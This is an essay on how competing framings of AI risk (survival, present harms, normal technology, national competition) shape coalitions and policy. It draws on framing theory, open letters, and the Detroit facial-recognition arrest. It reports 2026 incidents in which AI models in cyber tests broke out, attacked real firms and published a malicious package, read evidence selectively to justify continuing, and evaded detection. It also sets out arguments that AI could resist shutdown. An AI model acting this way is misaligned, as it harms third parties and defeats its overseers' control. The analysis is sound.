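# How Competing Framings of AI Risk Shape Coalitions and Policy

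## What framing is and how it could affect policy

People who want governments to control artificial intelligence disagree about what the danger is. Some fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people (the survival framing). Others point to current harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss and harm to children (the present-harms framing). A third group sees AI as a powerful general-purpose tool that spreads slowly and that ordinary means can keep under control (the normal-technology framing). Many people in government see AI mainly as a national asset that their country should develop faster than its rivals and protect from them (the competition-and-security framing). Each framing suggests different culprits and different laws. Campaigners and researchers therefore argue over which one should prevail and whether the choice changes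 policy at all.

All sides share some terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

A frame, or framing, is a way of describing an issue that selects a problem, a cause, a judgment and a remedy. These four parts come from a 1993 article by the communication scholar Robert Entman. The teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes his definition, in which a speaker picks out parts of "a perceived reality" and makes them more noticeable so as to promote one reading. In his cold war example, American news reports picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned them as atheistic aggressors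 and endorsed American support for the other side. A framing contest is a struggle between groups to make their own description the accepted one.

### Equivalent wordings and different emphases

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on framing, in which two groups received the same facts in different words. The first group, of 152 people, chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both programs save 200 people on average, and 72% chose Program A. The second group, of 155 people, read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under Program A, 400 people would die. Under Program B, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a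 two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose Program A. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the outcomes were identical, yet support for Program A differed by 50 percentage points.

Political scientists call this an equivalence effect. They distinguish it from an emphasis effect, in which speakers draw attention to different facts. The AI dispute consists almost entirely of emphasis effects. "AI could end humanity" and "AI is denying people loans" are separate claims that rest on separate evidence, so a listener who moves from one worry to the other may have learned something. This makes emphasis effects harder to interpret. In the disease problem, only the wording can explain the shift. But if a legislator hears about a cyberattack and then backs a licensing bill, the frame, the new information or the attack itself may have persuaded her. The 50-point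 gap from the experiment is no guide to how much the frame contributed.

### How movements use frames

Sociologists took up framing to explain why people join movements. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews a scheme in which organizers have three jobs. They say what is wrong and who is to blame (diagnostic framing), propose what to do about it (prognostic framing), and give people a reason to act (motivational framing). The last job is easy to overlook, but a person can accept a diagnosis completely without signing, protesting, donating, or voting.

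Some evidence suggests that doing the first two jobs well affects results. In a 2000 study of fifteen American organizations that campaigned on behalf of homeless people, Daniel Cress and David Snow found that clear diagnoses and remedies mattered more than any other factor to whether a group reached its goals. A group that blamed "the government" for "homelessness" had little to ask for, while one that complained about shelter conditions to the people who ran the shelters could name the change it wanted. Fifteen groups is a small sample, but the point also applies to AI, because "regulate AI" is about as vague as "end homelessness".

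Organizers also have to connect their frame to what possible supporters already think. Snow, Rochford, Worden and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements in the field, and identified four ways of doing this:

- Frame bridging links two separate framings so that their supporters can back one demand. Someone who fears extinction and someone who distrusts large companies might both want independent inspection of frontier AI.
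- Frame amplification strengthens a value the audience already holds. An American group that opposes data centers in the name of liberty is doing this.
- Frame extension widens a group's own frame to take in matters that were marginal to it but important to the people it hopes to recruit, as when an organization that began with extinction risk starts to campaign on electricity bills.
- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. It asks the most of the audience, who have to give up a view they held.

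Framing theory grew faster than the evidence for it. Benford (1997), one of its founders, wrote that it was time for systematic empirical studies, more than two decades after the sociologist Erving Goffman set out the idea of frame analysis. Researchers can easily credit a movement's victory to the frame it used, while movements that used a similar frame and lost get less study.

### Routes from framing to law

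A frame that persuades the public still has to get through a legislature, an agency or a court. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policy areas barely change for long periods. A small circle of officials, firms and experts runs each area, and the policy image and the venue protect that circle. The policy image is the prevailing public understanding of the issue, part fact and part feeling. The venue is the institution that has authority over the issue, such as a committee, agency, court or state.

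Opponents who lose in one venue look for a friendlier one, and a new public image of the issue gives that institution a reason to take it up. Its hearings and rulings then produce more bad news, which damages the old image. Policy can change quickly once this loop starts. In one of Baumgartner and Jones's cases, the Department of Agriculture registered pesticides while Americans associated them with plentiful food. After the public came to associate them with dead wildlife and human illness, other congressional committees and the courts took an interest, and in 1970 registration passed to the new Environmental Protection Agency. In the United States, it isn't yet settled which institutions will handle AI. State legislatures and courts have a natural claim to it if it is seen as a consumer product, and the White House and the Pentagon do if it is seen as a strategic asset.

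In Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, which he published in 1988 and later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists work together for a decade or more because they share the same beliefs. Sabatier sorted these beliefs by depth. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how far the state may reach into private business. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, such as whether the company or the government should decide when a model is safe to release. Secondary beliefs concern details such as thresholds and deadlines, and members bargain them away most readily. In this account, a new slogan achieves little, and policy shifts when an outside shock, such as a disaster or an election, changes who has power, or when coalitions slowly learn from experience.

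In a 1995 book on the politics of acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands, Maarten Hajer described alliances whose members have much less in common. Members of a "discourse coalition," as he called it, repeat the same short story about a problem but want different things from it, and they may never meet. The story's vagueness helps because each listener can find a separate concern in it. Hajer considered a story dominant only if people had to use it to sound credible and institutions had built it into their routines.

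In ordinary political use, a coalition is a set of groups that coordinate on a policy demand, whether or not they share reasons for it. Sabatier's theory implies that a coalition without common policy beliefs should split when its vague demand is drafted into a bill, while Hajer's implies that it can survive as long as its shared story is loose enough for every member to accept.

### One event under four framings

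In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three break-ins at real organizations.

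The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding the target was real.

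Anthropic first diagnosed the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is the match between a model's conduct and what its developers intend. In September Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January, and withdrew that diagnosis. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the incident while editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now described two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model read evidence selectively in a way that justified carrying on. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

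Anthropic's proposed remedies changed along with its diagnosis. In July it put most weight on tighter controls and monitoring around its tests. In September it gave more attention to alignment training and a coordinated slowing of frontier development, but still held that the break-ins would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. The open connection and the model's conduct were both causes, and Anthropic put a different one first in each account. By the company's account, much of this reframing came from new evidence.

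News organizations described the same event differently. ABC News ran *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) under a headline that added "on their own". Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) used a milder verb. Unlike the wordings in the disease problem, these are not equivalent, because "escaped" contains a disputed claim. Anthropic said that Claude had gone through an open path and had never deliberately tried to get out. The OpenAI case led to a similar dispute over the word "rogue". "Was this really running amok? No," the academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the companies' wording seemed to put the blame on the model. Describing a model as out of control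 can therefore suit both people who fear such systems and the company that was supposed to be supervising it.

Under the survival framing, the break-ins are early evidence that developers cannot reliably control what they build. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* grouped the two companies' cases together and called the Hugging Face attack a demonstration of misalignment. It warned that models would keep escaping unless developers deliberately slowed down, because capabilities were advancing much faster than computer security. Blame falls mainly on the technology and the race to build it. The remedy is to slow development or create a power to stop it. The Frontier Act, a House bill, would let the government suspend work on models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". AI companies' staff are plausible allies, since more than a thousand of them signed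 a July 28 letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

People who use the present-harms framing accuse those same companies of causing harm. The closest example is a statement by JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, in the group's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other firms had warned of coming AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked for government investment. Branch replied that their own systems had attacked other companies while their lobbyists fought regulation, and called for binding rules, independent oversight and accountability. Consumer groups, unions and civil-rights organizations could readily support these demands. The example doesn't fit the framing perfectly, because the immediate victims were organizations with weak passwords and exposed databases rather than the job applicants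 and children it usually focuses on.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who coined the phrase "AI as normal technology", see the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as primarily a security problem. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call for companies to be liable for what their agents do and for more investment in AI control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do even when its aims are wrong. They expect an extra dollar to achieve more in control than in alignment. Security practitioners, many of whom blame the break-ins on missing basic precautions, are their obvious allies. But Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with them that thirty-year-old methods will be enough, and they share several policy proposals with the AI safety community. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

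Under the competition-and-security framing, the main danger is losing the lead. The day before Anthropic's disclosure, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that President Trump was considering controls after the OpenAI breach but wanted to balance them against staying ahead of China. A week later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures under discussion between the administration and the companies, which were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. This framing places little blame on the firms because the government needs them. Its remedy is a confidential arrangement, which keeps the matter within the executive branch, and its natural allies are security agencies, contractors and politicians worried about China. Lawmakers criticized the strategy as "ad-hoc",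 at least partly because they disagreed about who should be in charge.

Some groups combined these descriptions. More than forty organizations signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a letter about OpenAI's case, not Anthropic's. They included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, along with Black Voters Matter Fund, Friends of the Earth and an association of voice actors. The letter mentions neither extinction nor discrimination. The signatories attribute the incident to decisions OpenAI made, and ask Congress to investigate and to consider stronger safeguards in law. This is a fairly pure example of frame bridging. It also required little compromise, since an investigation commits nobody to a threshold, a licensing agency or a ban. The letter therefore cannot settle whether Sabatier or Hajer better explains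 such alliances.

### Three checks on claims about framing

Advocates often credit a law to the frame that its supporters used. Three checks help to test such a claim.

1. Did the framing change before the policy did? If officials had already chosen a course and the new language came afterwards, the language may be no more than a justification. Dated records of coverage and opinion help here, such as those William Gamson and Andre Modigliani assembled for nuclear power. Passing this check is not enough, because one event can change both. Talk of escaping models and talk of federal controls both increased in July 2026, straight after the same disclosures.

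2. Did similar cases with different framings end differently? The best comparisons involve two places or two bills that are alike in most other respects. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins look like a natural pair, and they make a poor one. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, while Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Any difference in how legislators treated the two companies might come from that.

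3. Could money, events, institutions or party politics explain the outcome alone? Lobbying budgets, a disaster, a veto or a president's instructions to his party can each decide the fate of a bill whatever words its sponsors choose. The confidential talks at the White House are a case in point. Federal contracts gave the companies a motive to cooperate, and a president can act faster than Congress, so the talks might well have taken the same course if nobody had mentioned China. Framing could still have mattered in a smaller way, by settling which of several available remedies officials reached for once the event had forced them to act.

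## AI as a threat to human survival

People who hold the survival framing think that AI companies are trying to build something they will not be able to control, and that a failure might leave no one alive to try again. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning research, made this case to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution, and instead describe themselves as locked in a race to make their systems more powerful.

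### The diagnosis

The argument has several steps, and a critic can reject any of them. It starts from AI companies' own plans. Several say they want to build superintelligence and are working toward recursive self-improvement. In this process, an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help and the successor does the same, so human researchers would no longer set the pace of AI development.

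The next step in the argument is that engineers can watch how a modern model behaves but have no reliable way to tell what aims it has acquired. They train it by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. NPR (2025), which interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that people who want AI development to stop think the methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder. Almost any aim would give a capable system reasons to resist shutdown and to gather money and computing power, because these help with nearly everything. If the system also plans, persuades and hacks better than people do, they may be unable to stop it.

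In this argument, competition explains why the companies continue despite the risk. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that every frontier company underinvests in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If so, a manager can believe all the earlier steps of the argument and still see no point in stopping alone.

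Critics often call the argument speculative. For years its proponents had little evidence beyond thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations, but assessments in 2026 gave them more. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). OpenAI published similar though less alarming evidence later in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). On control, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio) summarizes the year's incidents of agents escaping containment to cheat on assigned tasks, trying to evade detection, and coordinating toward goals that nobody had specified.

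This is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and that developers cannot yet keep their agents within bounds. It is much weaker evidence that AI threatens human survival. Doubling the pace of research is well short of a model training its successor unaided, and skeptics can interpret the break-outs as shortcuts the software took to finish its task. People who see AI as a threat to survival reply that these shortcuts worry them because a far more capable system with the same habit would be much harder to stop. Tests of today's models cannot settle what future systems would do, so both sides still rely partly on speculation.

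### The remedies and the motive

People's support for drastic policies depends on how much of the argument that AI threatens human survival they accept. Someone who thinks experts could spot a dangerous model, but doubts that companies would look hard enough, may be satisfied with mandatory testing before release. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get a government's permission to train or release a model, which shifts the burden of proof to them. Limits on compute, the processing power used in training, appeal to people who distrust tests, because inspectors can count chips and find data centers more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. A pause or a ban makes most sense to someone who believes that nobody currently knows how to make superintelligence safe.

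Legislators were considering versions of the milder remedies in November 2026. Hashim and colleagues reported that Californian proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories, and that Representative Lori Trahan had added to her Frontier Act a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Bengio wants something closer to arms control, with treaties and international institutions, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

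Any such treaty has to deal with the AI race. Bengio recalls the American offer in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

People who see AI as a threat to human survival argue for action because extinction would be irreversible. Regulators normally learn from accidents. When a drug injures people, an agency withdraws it and the rules improve. Extinction would allow no such correction, so they regard waiting for proof as reckless. Someone can accept the full case for a pause without thinking extinction is likely, for example while putting the chance at one in ten.

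The same motive can also lead to despair. Hashim and colleagues found that some people in the AI safety community had given up on policy altogether amid predictions that recursive self-improvement might arrive as early as the following summer. Hashim and colleagues considered this response defeatist and premature.

### Three public statements

The framing entered mainstream politics through short public statements with many signatories. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that May that more than 1,000 experts had signed, including Bengio. Elon Musk also signed, but Semafor's *The AI factions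 of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not.

The letter did not lead to a pause, but it brought the support of well-known scientists and a famous businessman to a worry that had been confined to a small group.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause, licensing or legislation. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. This time the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed too. Critics have charged ever since that talk of extinction serves the companies. That charge is more plausible for this statement than for a demand that the companies stop.

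The statement gave legislators little guidance on what to do, but its signatories made extinction a respectable subject. In June 2023, one journalist's impression was that the "ward-off-doomsday people" commanded the public narrative about AI (Fortune, 2023).

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned with a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and kept under control, and strong public support for doing so. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers at the launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump. The total soon passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety called the signers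 the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, citing religious leaders, five Nobel laureates and politicians from left and right.

The preamble helps explain this breadth. It lists extinction last, after people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity, and risks to national security. This frame extension lets a nationalist who worries about workers and a former official who worries about security support the same ban for their own reasons. Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor, both signed.

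The demand also leaves open who would measure a scientific consensus, how much public support counts as strong, and which government would enforce the ban against the others. Such a group would be most likely to disagree on these questions.

The three texts suggest that people who see AI as a threat to human survival could win the support of company heads or make a firm demand, but not both. The company heads did not join the call for a temporary pause. They then signed the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them, and were absent from the launch of the later call for a ban.

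It is harder to show that any of the statements changed policy. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) observed that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 letter. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* announced that AI safety had entered the political mainstream. It connected the change with the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which it said had made cybersecurity and safety more visible in Washington. It also noted that American and Chinese leaders had just discussed AI safety in Beijing. The Center had put years into public statements and had good reason to credit them, so its emphasis on events is some evidence that events mattered more.

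### What the framing offers a coalition

Extinction would kill Republicans and Democrats, the rich and the poor, and the staff of AI companies. People don't need to belong to a particular class, profession or minority to have a stake in preventing it, or accept another group's grievance before joining the effort. This makes the framing unusually good at attracting signatories who seem to have little in common.

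This framing also gives authority to scientists and laboratory staff. Most people can tell when a landlord or an employer has treated them badly, but they have to rely on people with inside knowledge of AI systems to judge whether the next model will slip out of its developers' control. Bengio and Benton are persuasive partly because they speak against their own interests or past. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Relying on experts weakens the coalition's case whenever they contradict each other, and many of its best witnesses draw salaries from the companies they are warning about.

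The framing's main weakness is that it names no particular injured group. Movements usually grow around people who have already been harmed, such as tenants, patients or bereaved parents, who can testify to a committee, join organizations and sue. No one can yet sue over a future extinction. People would also benefit from its prevention whether or not they helped, so they have less reason to do more than sign a statement. This may be changing, since AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control by late November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But these victims have suffered break-ins or similar damage, and better security and compensation could resolve their complaints.

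A movement that cannot recruit from people who have already been harmed tends to depend on donors, and in American politics one of its largest donors is an AI company. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit at the center of the network that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. The network's supporters think frontier laboratories need binding rules now, while some of their allies would prefer that those laboratories, including Anthropic, stop work.

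### Stopping development or staying in the lead

That disagreement became public in the autumn of 2026. On October 8, a month after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Bengio appealed to laboratory staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was failing to slow the race, partly because it conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the companies' reasons for racing, whether against China or another American firm, and did not expect governments to regulate in time.

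Bengio suggested that his readers work instead for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had recently won more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, and he told his readers that it lacked people like them. Bengio therefore has an interest in their decision, but his suggestion also answers the complaint that safety researchers who quit have nowhere useful to go.

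The blogger Scott Alexander took the opposite view. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on October 31, sorts the available strategies into two plans. Under Plan A, the world agrees to pause AI development, preferably for decades, while researchers work on alignment. If that effort fails, Plan C is for the companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just short of superintelligence. They would use their lead over everyone else to do safety research with the help of very advanced AI, then release a system they hoped was aligned just before their rivals caught up.

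Alexander prefers Plan A and admits that Plan C is dangerous. He objects to what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that responsible companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their safety-minded employees should resign. Plan C requires those companies to be far ahead and to have many alignment researchers. He thinks SURA gives up this fallback and does little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

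In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described the debate in *AISN #85* as a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing capabilities and ensuring that the developers considered most responsible lead. The two camps' stated positions are closer than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are few and smaller than they first appear.

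Plan C depends partly on the size of Anthropic's lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), by a LessWrong user, presents the case for Anthropic, which is that it has one of the few fully worked-out plans, that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead. If that is right, Plan C would give researchers a few weeks to work on a problem that years of research have not solved, and racing to gain those weeks would have left everyone with less time.

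Another question is whether a company that stops must stay stopped. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a laboratory halt its capability research unilaterally and resume training if nobody follows. Its staff would work on alignment and products in the meantime, so it would lose less than Alexander assumes. Irving also doubts that companies will keep a promise to pause once others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. His proposal answers much of Alexander's objection, although a company could still lose ground while waiting to see who joined.

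Mowshowitz also considers it wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, and thinks anyone who does so needs an extremely good reason. Forecasts about who would otherwise lead AI development cannot settle this moral question.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for American dominance. In both, he argues, people who regard themselves as the good guys accelerate so that worse people do not get there first. He thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies,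 though he accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one.

That answer addresses Alexander's intentions better than it addresses Buterin's complaint. Under Plan C, the public would have to trust a few firms with a decision that affects everyone, which is awkward for a framing that draws its appeal from everyone being at risk. Plan C also borrows the logic of the competition-and-security framing, which makes it one way to support both slowing AI down and winning the race. The Internet Governance Project (2026) noted that these positions contradict each other, yet many of the main players want to believe both.

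On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Soares, the center's director Dan Hendrycks, and leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. Other signers have little sympathy for the survival framing. Émile Torres is a prominent critic of the philosophy behind much of it, and Guillaume Verdon is known for urging faster AI development. The psychologist Steven Pinker signed less than two months after *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) appeared under a subtitle warning that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

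The wording does not mention extinction or call for a law, and it puts the concentration of power alongside the loss of control. This allowed an attack on one company's conduct to attract people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. The attack also set part of the safety movement against the company that supplies much of the movement's political money and that supporters of Plan C have most reason to want in the lead.

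## AI as a source of present harms and concentrated power

People who hold the present-harms framing start with someone AI has already hurt, such as a rejected job applicant or a man arrested by mistake, who can describe the injury. A particular company built the system, a particular employer or agency used it, and existing law on discrimination, wrongful arrest or privacy covers what they owed that person. Critics can dispute how common such injuries are, or whether AI caused a given one, but the argument does not depend on predicting what future systems will do.

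People who hold this framing disagree about whether extinction also deserves attention. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, calls the problems of AI widespread and multiplying but denies that any "involves a digital demon that kills us all". Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking them categorically above present harms.

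### Fairness research and a wrongful arrest

The framing took shape in the 2010s among researchers who tested automated systems for bias. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces it to research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. In the paper's deliberately simplified account, this camp sees a biased system as a symptom of prejudice and inequality in society. It also holds that developers have a great deal of control over what they build and should answer for the results.

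In *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the best-known early studies of AI harms, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 people to test three companies' software for guessing a person's gender. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University in 2017, turned research of this kind into policy proposals.

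A case in Detroit shows how an injury can lead to a legal remedy. In October 2018 a thief took about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop there. Investigators ran a blurry still from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburbs. A detective showed a lineup that included the photo to a security contractor, who had seen the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

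The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped Williams sue the city in 2021. His lawyers relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, and on Michigan's civil-rights act, neither of which mentions AI. In June 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to settle and agreed to new rules. Its officers may no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a lineup that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to audit cases back to 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

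The framing is at its most persuasive in this case, though the remedy took more than four years and binds only one police department. During the lawsuit, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The cause of the original error is also uncertain. Biased software, a poor image and a careless detective could each have produced it, and the settlement mostly deals with the detective's part.

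### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models by some of the best-known researchers in this tradition: Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The four researchers did not welcome the citation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

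Three days after the letter appeared, DAIR published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) began by agreeing with part of the letter. They too wanted watermarks and other ways to tell real from synthetic media, and had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

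They then listed three current harms that they said the letter ignored:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the supply of reliable information.
- A few people are gaining power, which worsens inequality.

They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language encourages people to trust a program's output and to blame the program when something goes wrong, instead of the builders who are responsible. They therefore called mainly for transparency and accountability, with companies required to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out.

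The letter argued that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI development. Gebru and colleagues agreed, but did not want to leave those decisions to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering AI output. They also rejected the letter's advice that society should adapt to coming disruption. In their view, companies were choosing to race to build larger systems for profit, and regulation could change those choices.

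The reply was unfair to the letter in one respect, since the letter did ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs, and it called for liability for harm caused by AI. The reply's charge of hype is also less convincing now, because by 2026 models were breaking into real companies' systems during tests. Its demand that builders answer for their products remains sound, and applies to those break-ins as much as to a biased hiring tool.

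### What the remedies can reach

In 2018 AI Now proposed that public agencies publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, so that outsiders could challenge it. AlgorithmWatch is developing a version based on fundamental rights. Müller and Spielkamp want such assessments to compare risks systematically, state the limits of the method and include a wide range of people's views. Bristow and colleagues find that people worried about extinction share this interest in anticipating harm, which makes assessments a natural subject for frame bridging. The weakness of assessments is that an agency can write a thorough one and then use the system anyway.

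Bans are suited to uses of AI that would be objectionable even if the software were accurate. Perfectly accurate facial recognition, for example, would still let a government track everyone at a protest. San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

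Liability makes a company pay after an injury and gives it a reason to prevent the next one. The populist journalist Sirota (2026) cites earlier liability laws as proof that governments can limit the risks of a new technology. But victims can sue only if they know what happened. Williams learned in custody that a computer had picked him out, whereas a rejected applicant may never find out that software ranked her. Other remedies, including liability, therefore often depend on disclosure.

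Data rights apply earlier, when a company collects the material. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before scanning someone's face, and it lets people sue companies that don't. Writers' and actors' unions want a similar consent rule, and payment, for work that companies use to train models.

### From bias to power and cost

By 2026 a more combative version of the present-harms framing had become prominent in the United States. In *AI Factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage divides American AI politics into six factions, with "AI Ethics" and "AI Populists" as separate groups. The AI Ethics faction uses "safety" to mean freedom from bias and discrimination. Its members have influence but, as Gage noted after the November elections, do no political spending. AI Populists focus on who holds power. In Gage's account, they believe that most people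 are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as real grievances and as a way to recruit people to larger demands about wealth and power.

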